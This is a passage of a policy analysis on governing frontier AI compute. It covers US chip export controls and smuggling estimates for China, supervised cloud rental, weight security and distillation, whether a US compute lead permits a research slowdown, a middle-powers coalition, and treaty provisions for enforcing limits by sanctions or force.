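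Officials will consider licences case by case, so the United States could still allow some renting under supervision. A treaty could allow the same for a country that was not ready to join. The provider would know who the customer was, could look for signs of forbidden training and could cut off access the same day. Supervised renting works best for inference, because a customer who has finished training can download the weights and no longer needs the provider's permission to use them.

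Refusing to rent cloud computing to developers means losing the ability to monitor what they do with it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The firm thinks Chinese developers may now train their models at home and run them overseas. If so, the rule would move training, the activity that matters most to a regime, to places the regime can't monitor.

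### Models that can do AI research

A model that automates research is at first easier to deny than a chip. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can see every request and block a customer or a whole country within minutes, without anyone having to trace a shipment.

This control ends if the developer publishes the weights or a spy takes them. A model of one terabyte would take a little over two hours to copy over an ordinary business connection of one gigabit a second:

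8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds.

Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research group Forethought, that the leading developers are not currently on course to protect their models against a foreign state. In 2024 Belfield reported that no company had reached even the third of five security levels set by RAND, an American research institute. The third level should stop most criminal groups and disloyal employees, while the top two are meant to stop attacks by states.

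Imitation is even harder to stop because it can look like ordinary use. A rival can distil a model through paid accounts, perhaps in several countries. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt this practice and tighten its chip controls. A developer can block suspicious accounts, but a model that is useful for research has to give detailed answers, which are also good training data.

American export rules now require a foreign data centre to get a licence before renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, but they no longer have a category for the model weights those chips might produce. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, but nobody enforced it, and the November rule abolished it.

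Limits on chips still help after a model leaks. An outsider with a ninth of a rival's computing power could run about a ninth as many copies, so its automated research would probably be slower. But the limits would do little to prevent harm that a few copies could cause.

A regime can also keep a model from outsiders by not building it. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower progress in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse methods to steal. Monitoring at home and denial abroad then work together. A regime that built powerful research models for its members would have to guard them from everyone else indefinitely, and outsiders would have good reason to call it a monopoly.

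### What American controls have done to China's chip supply

The US controls on chip sales to China, in place since October 2022, are the best available test of denial. They test only half of the two-sided rule, because China cannot regain access by joining a regime. Belfield presents the Secure Chips Agreement as an improvement partly for this reason.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

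At 40 per cent utilisation, 660,000 H100-equivalents could complete a frontier run of 2026 in

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (660,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 13 days.

This overstates the danger, because smuggled chips go to many buyers and no developer has all of them in one place. The last column of the table assumes that one developer has a tenth of them.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Time for a frontier run with all of them | Time with a tenth of them |
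|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 30 days | 10 months |
| 660,000 | 13 days | 4 months |
| 1.6 million | 5 days | 8 weeks |

Even at the median estimate, a developer with a tenth of the chips could train a frontier-sized model every four months. Belfield thought in 2024 that smuggling was too small to matter, but anyone designing a chip agreement can no longer safely assume that.

Other evidence supports a large figure. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion exported to China. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used official Chinese records and trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably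 make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after investigators found banned B300 chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The quantity may indeed be small compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales, but the smuggled chips' share of China's supply would matter more to a regime.

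The controls have also encouraged rival chip makers, though it is hard to tell by how much. Mills reports that Chinese companies held 41 per cent of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. Market share can be a misleading measure of this, because Chinese makers would have gained share even with flat output once Nvidia could no longer sell its best products.

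Output is a better measure, and it is still low. Estimates of Huawei's production in 2026 average about 390,000 H200-equivalents, less than 3 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide in January. Huawei's best available chip has about 60 per cent of an H100's performance. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limits how many chips the company can assemble, though Chinese memory makers expect to produce more in 2027 and 2028.

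Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty to controls on chip-making equipment and to unstable, badly documented software for Chinese chips. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Controls on equipment therefore seem to have worked better than controls on chips. Only a few suppliers make the most advanced machines, and a lithography machine is much harder to smuggle than a graphics card.

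### What the controls did to visibility and trust

Denying chips to China makes it harder to know how many it has, because smuggled chips go undeclared. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than enough for several frontier runs at once. If China were a member of an inspection regime, its government would have to declare those chips. Without one, analysts have to infer their existence from trade statistics, court papers and finished products. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that in November researchers identified signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models that had already been built.

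The controls have made little visible difference to how far behind Chinese models are. According to Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from the Hoover Institution, American developers are six to nine months ahead and have about seven times as much computing power. The gap might be smaller without the controls, but a country can apparently stay within a year of the frontier with far fewer chips. Smuggling, remote access, published methods and distillation would all help explain that.

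The controls also burden other countries. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. But companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. An American company can build a data centre in Malaysia with fewer formalities than a Malaysian company can. Belfield expected an agreement based on denial to be criticised for this kind of unequal treatment, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been. A treaty would look fairer if access depended on whether buyers accepted inspection rather than on where they or their parent companies were based.

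The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the controls partly to a belief that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. Someone who believes that will see little reason to offer a rival a way to regain access.

Enforcement has also depended on diplomacy. In November the Treasury Secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested the delay might have been meant to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. When Commerce issued the new rule, the same week as a presidential visit to China, officials prepared for Chinese retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). A treaty with automatic penalties would leave less room for such delays,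 but it would also make it harder to keep a dispute over chips from spoiling other negotiations.

Supporters of the controls disagree about their purpose. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its lead in computing power. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to bring about a mutual deal. The United States can bargain with denial only if it is willing to give some of it up, which it could not do if it wanted a permanent lead.

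### Can a lead in chips pay for a slowdown?

In a study for Forethought, Parrack argues that the United States can slow its AI research and still stay ahead of China because its main advantage is in computing power, of which it has about nine times as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar argument and puts the ratio at ten.

A single leading American company has a smaller advantage, with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, which is consistent with research speed growing with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.9). The American company could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

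Parrack adds that slowing down might cause little delay overall. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their weights. Without that protection, a lead of a few months could disappear overnight.

The same rule can test a specific limit. Suppose an American company may use only 15 per cent of its compute for research, the cap that Larsen and Dean modelled, while a Chinese company uses 64 per cent, the share in their example before a cap. With 3.5 times as many chips, the American company's research compute would be

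(0.15 × 3.5) ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.82

of its rival's, and its research speed √0.82 ≈ 0.91. It would lose about one month of its lead each year, so a lead of six months would last more than five years. On these assumptions, Forethought's conclusion holds even for a strict cap.

The conclusion is less robust if China pools its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one laboratory. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the 1.7 million Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. If a pooled Chinese project had as much compute as the largest American developer, the same calculation gives a speed ratio of √(0.15 ÷ 0.64) ≈ 0.48, and a six-month lead would last about a year.

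Pooling would be hard for China because the government would have to take chips from nearly every other user and connect machines of different kinds in different cities. CSIS also points out that frontier runs may need millions of GPUs by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make pooling harder still. But if China did pool its chips, the United States would probably have to do the same or raise the cap.

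Forethought's argument also fails if export controls fail, and the lead in chips can shrink even while controls remain in place. If American customers bought a million H200s, the January rule could allow China to buy 500,000 legally, which would add about a quarter to the computing power it had at the end of 2025. A government that relied on its lead in chips while slowing its own research would have to be much stricter about licences and smuggling than the United States has been.

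The United States might also lose its lead without noticing. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who warns that a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up. To slow down safely, a government has to know how good its rival's unreleased models are. Denial makes that difficult because the government would have to rely on intelligence agencies instead of inspectors. A cautious government could set its cap a margin above its best estimate of Chinese research compute, but the smuggling figures alone vary so widely that the margin would have to be large.

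### A coalition without a superpower

Under the middle-powers plan, by contrast, the strongest developers would begin outside the regime. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could therefore make it very hard for either superpower to obtain new frontier chips.

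However, a superpower could get the members to leave one by one. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and many of the others sell a large share of their exports to America or China. A superpower could threaten a member with tariffs, or offer it chips and military protection if it left. Each departure would weaken the coalition and make the next one easier. The members with the most control over chips would face the most pressure.

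Dealing with countries separately already has some precedent. ABC News reports that bills in the US Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chip makers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lists import restrictions and worse export terms in its November rule among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. The United States could use the same tools against a country that restricted exports to America.

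The plan partly addresses the risk of retaliation. No penalties apply until the coalition is large, and members then act together, so a superpower that wants to retaliate has to choose among many targets. Members would share the blame, but retaliation could still hurt some more than others. The coalition would therefore also need a fund to compensate a member under attack, or a promise that all members would retaliate together.

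The coalition's designers hope it will eventually grow big enough that either the United States or China could badly hurt the other by joining, which would change both superpowers' calculations. They concede that diplomatic pressure would have to work early, because a government that believed it was close to a decisive advantage might accept years of economic isolation to reach it.

### From sanctions to force

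Sanctions can produce an agreement that does not last. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. A country deciding whether to give up its chips would want assurance that the other side could not withdraw after an election.

Under the treaty draft, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence may sabotage the work through cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that takes such action must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons as soon as security permits and say what would make it stop. The treaty's council reviews the action only afterwards.

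Members promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks, but the most likely target would be a non-member, which has made no such promise. If the target had nuclear weapons, the threat of an attack might not be credible, and an attack could itself cause a catastrophe. An appeal to the Security Council would not help much against the United States or China, because each has a veto.

The risk that members will use force also depends on how much they can see. They would have detailed records from declared sites in their own countries, but for a non-member they might have only satellite images, a gap in the trade figures and an informer's account. They could easily mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden one, or dismiss a real warning. Offering non-members limited access to chips, such as supervised rental, in exchange for limited inspections would give members better evidence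 before they had to decide whether to use force.
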